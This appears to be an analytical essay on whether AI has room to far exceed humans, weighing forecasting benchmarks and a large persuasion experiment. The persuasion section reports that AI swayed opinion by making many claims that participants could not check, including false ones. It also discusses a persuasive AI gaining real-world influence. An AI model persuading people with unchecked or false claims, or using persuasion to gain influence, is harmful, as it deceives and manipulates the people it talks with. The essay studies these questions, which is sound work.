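Someone who starts undecided has odds of 1 to 1, or a 50% belief in "many". Chess and Go would almost certainly have headroom even if only one task in twenty did, because they involve no luck and require more calculation than anyone can do. So superiority at such games might have a 95% chance on "many" and a 90% chance on "few". The ratio is 1.06, which raises belief in "many" to about 51%.

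The table compares this with other kinds of evidence. All the probabilities are illustrative.

| What someone observes | Chance on "many" | Chance on "few" | Ratio | Belief in "many" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI far ahead at a game that is easy to score and simulate | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| The same, for someone who thought games needed human judgement | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 61% |
| AI far ahead at one real task drawn at random | 50% | 5% | 10 | 91% |
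| AI far ahead at a task that sceptics had named as out of reach | 30% | 2% | 15 | 94% |

Adding more games doesn't raise the belief much. Three games would raise it only to 54% even if they were independent evidence, and they aren't, because researchers chose them for the same reasons and built the programs with related methods.

The 61% row explains why the games impressed some people more than others. People who had expected programs to need decades to beat the best Go players could reasonably change their minds when AlphaGo won, while those who already regarded Go as a calculation problem learned much less.

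The same selection effect limits what sceptics can infer. If AI lags at tasks that are hard to score, that may be because developers can't train it well on them, and people could still be far from the limit. Such a lag is likely on both the sceptics' and the defenders' views, so it is weak evidence for either, about as weak as a win at chess.

More informative evidence has to come from tasks that nobody picked for being easy for machines. Narayanan and Kapoor supplied two such tasks, forecasting and persuasion, by making predictions about them. Astral Codex Ten calls forecasting "a great test case".

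Forecasts can be scored exactly. According to Hindustan Times, developers can also wipe a program's memory, show it only the information available before a past event, and test different instructions on the same question. This gives a forecasting program some of the repeated practice that AlphaZero had, although there are only so many past events to ask about.

### Forecasting

The exact conditions of the prediction matter to the result. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They add that they aren't sure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poorly calibrated probabilities.

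By the summer of 2026, AI was close to the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores programs on questions about future events and compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several programs were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One of them, from the firm Cassi AI, ranked slightly higher than the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

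On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal contest on a forecasting website, open to people and programs. Other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. In the spring, people had taken the top two places, and Metaculus's own forecasters had given a program only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. But the Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, and the more programs enter, the more likely it is that one of them has a lucky run.

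None of this tests the prediction as stated. The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions, and it planned a new round for the autumn of 2026. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters worked largely alone, whereas they normally work in teams that discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the result, but Narayanan and Kapoor did specify teams. The company says in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the leading AI laboratories have not accepted its invitation to a proper contest.

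*AI forecasting in 2026* reviews 11 analyses and reports that Metaculus's team of professional forecasters had beaten the team of bots in every comparison up to that point. Metaculus still found the professionals ahead in a tournament from January to April 2026, in which 173 bots forecast 297 questions, though the gap had almost closed.

Some programs may also be borrowing human judgement. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for its market questions, and that price already combines many people's forecasts. Good Judgment points out that one model's forecasts, those of GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the entrants with enough results to test had done worse than the price, and that none had beaten it after allowing for the number of tests. Without that allowance, at the usual 5% threshold, luck alone would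 make about 25 of every 500 entrants look better than the market. The superforecasters hadn't beaten the price either, so the result suggests that the market is hard for anyone to beat but doesn't show that people are better than programs.

The prediction therefore holds as worded, but only narrowly. Parity with people fits both views, since a program on its way to a much higher level must first reach the human one, and a program near the limit would stop there.

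Researchers disagree about how much higher that level could be. A 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football and 6% on film takings, which suggests that the remaining error is mostly chance. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately match teams to keep results uncertain. He uses the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where lower is better and guessing 50% every time scores 0.25. Good forecasters improved on that score by about 0.04 in the sports study, while Metaculus professionals improved on it by 0.13.

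That comparison shows that geopolitics is more predictable than football, but it doesn't show how much better than the professionals a forecaster could be. To estimate that, Alexander makes three other comparisons. They imply that when an event is going to happen and the market puts it at 50%, the best possible forecaster would on average say 54%, 56% or 62%. He admits these calculations are rough. The highest figure depends on how far chess engines have surpassed the best players, so it assumes that forecasting resembles chess, which is the point in dispute.

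If programs level off at forecasting, Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may also turn out to be right about persuasion and research, at least for a while. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that this would give them too much credit, which seems right. A plateau caused by the randomness of elections would not show that people are near the limit at designing drugs.

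AI forecasters are also weaker on the questions that matter most to decision-makers, such as how a policy would change the crime rate. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions in a test about a year earlier. The experts Scott Alexander consulted for the post thought AI systems were improving but still behind the top superforecasters.

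### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The best test of AI persuasion so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covers almost 19,000 conversations. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

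The human persuaders had considerable help. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers moved opinion 5.9 points less than the AI did. In the main opinion experiments, no individual persuader was reliably better than the AI.

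The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved by only about one point, which could have been chance. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

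Speed seems to matter because it lets the AI make more claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across the groups, the change in opinion closely tracked the number of claims. Accuracy mattered less, and participants mostly could not tell when a persuader's claims were false.

This result partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who named speed as the main human limitation. It also undermines their view that speed is irrelevant in most areas, since typing an argument is an ordinary task and people lost at it because they were too slow. They could excuse slow typing as a minor limitation, like poor calibration, but if they excused every limitation that made people lose, no result could contradict their prediction.

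The study doesn't refute the prediction as written. In the final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more than the comparison group, while those who talked to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7p more. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed tests of this kind in 2025, arguing that people often give to charity voluntarily. The human persuaders also worked alone and couldn't paste in prepared text, so the study didn't test a team with simple tools.

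The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the opinion experiments. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, an effect too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders still had an effect on donations.

Outside experiments, the audience can leave. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI systems' success at persuading people in studies has not carried over to the outside world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects gaining real influence to be harder than changing someone's opinion in a conversation. Persuasion illustrates the sceptics' distinction between capability and power better than chess does, because a persuasive program, unlike a chess engine, could in principle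 use its skill to gain influence. Tadepalli adds that persuasion is one of the few tasks without a clear score where researchers can compare test results with what happens outside the tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have published a response to the 2026 results. Their condition about self-interest will be hard to test, because no ethics committee would let researchers see whether an AI can talk people into serious harm. Researchers could test a milder version by giving participants a choice between two payments, telling them truthfully which is larger, and having an AI and a team of trained people with prepared material each argue for the smaller one.
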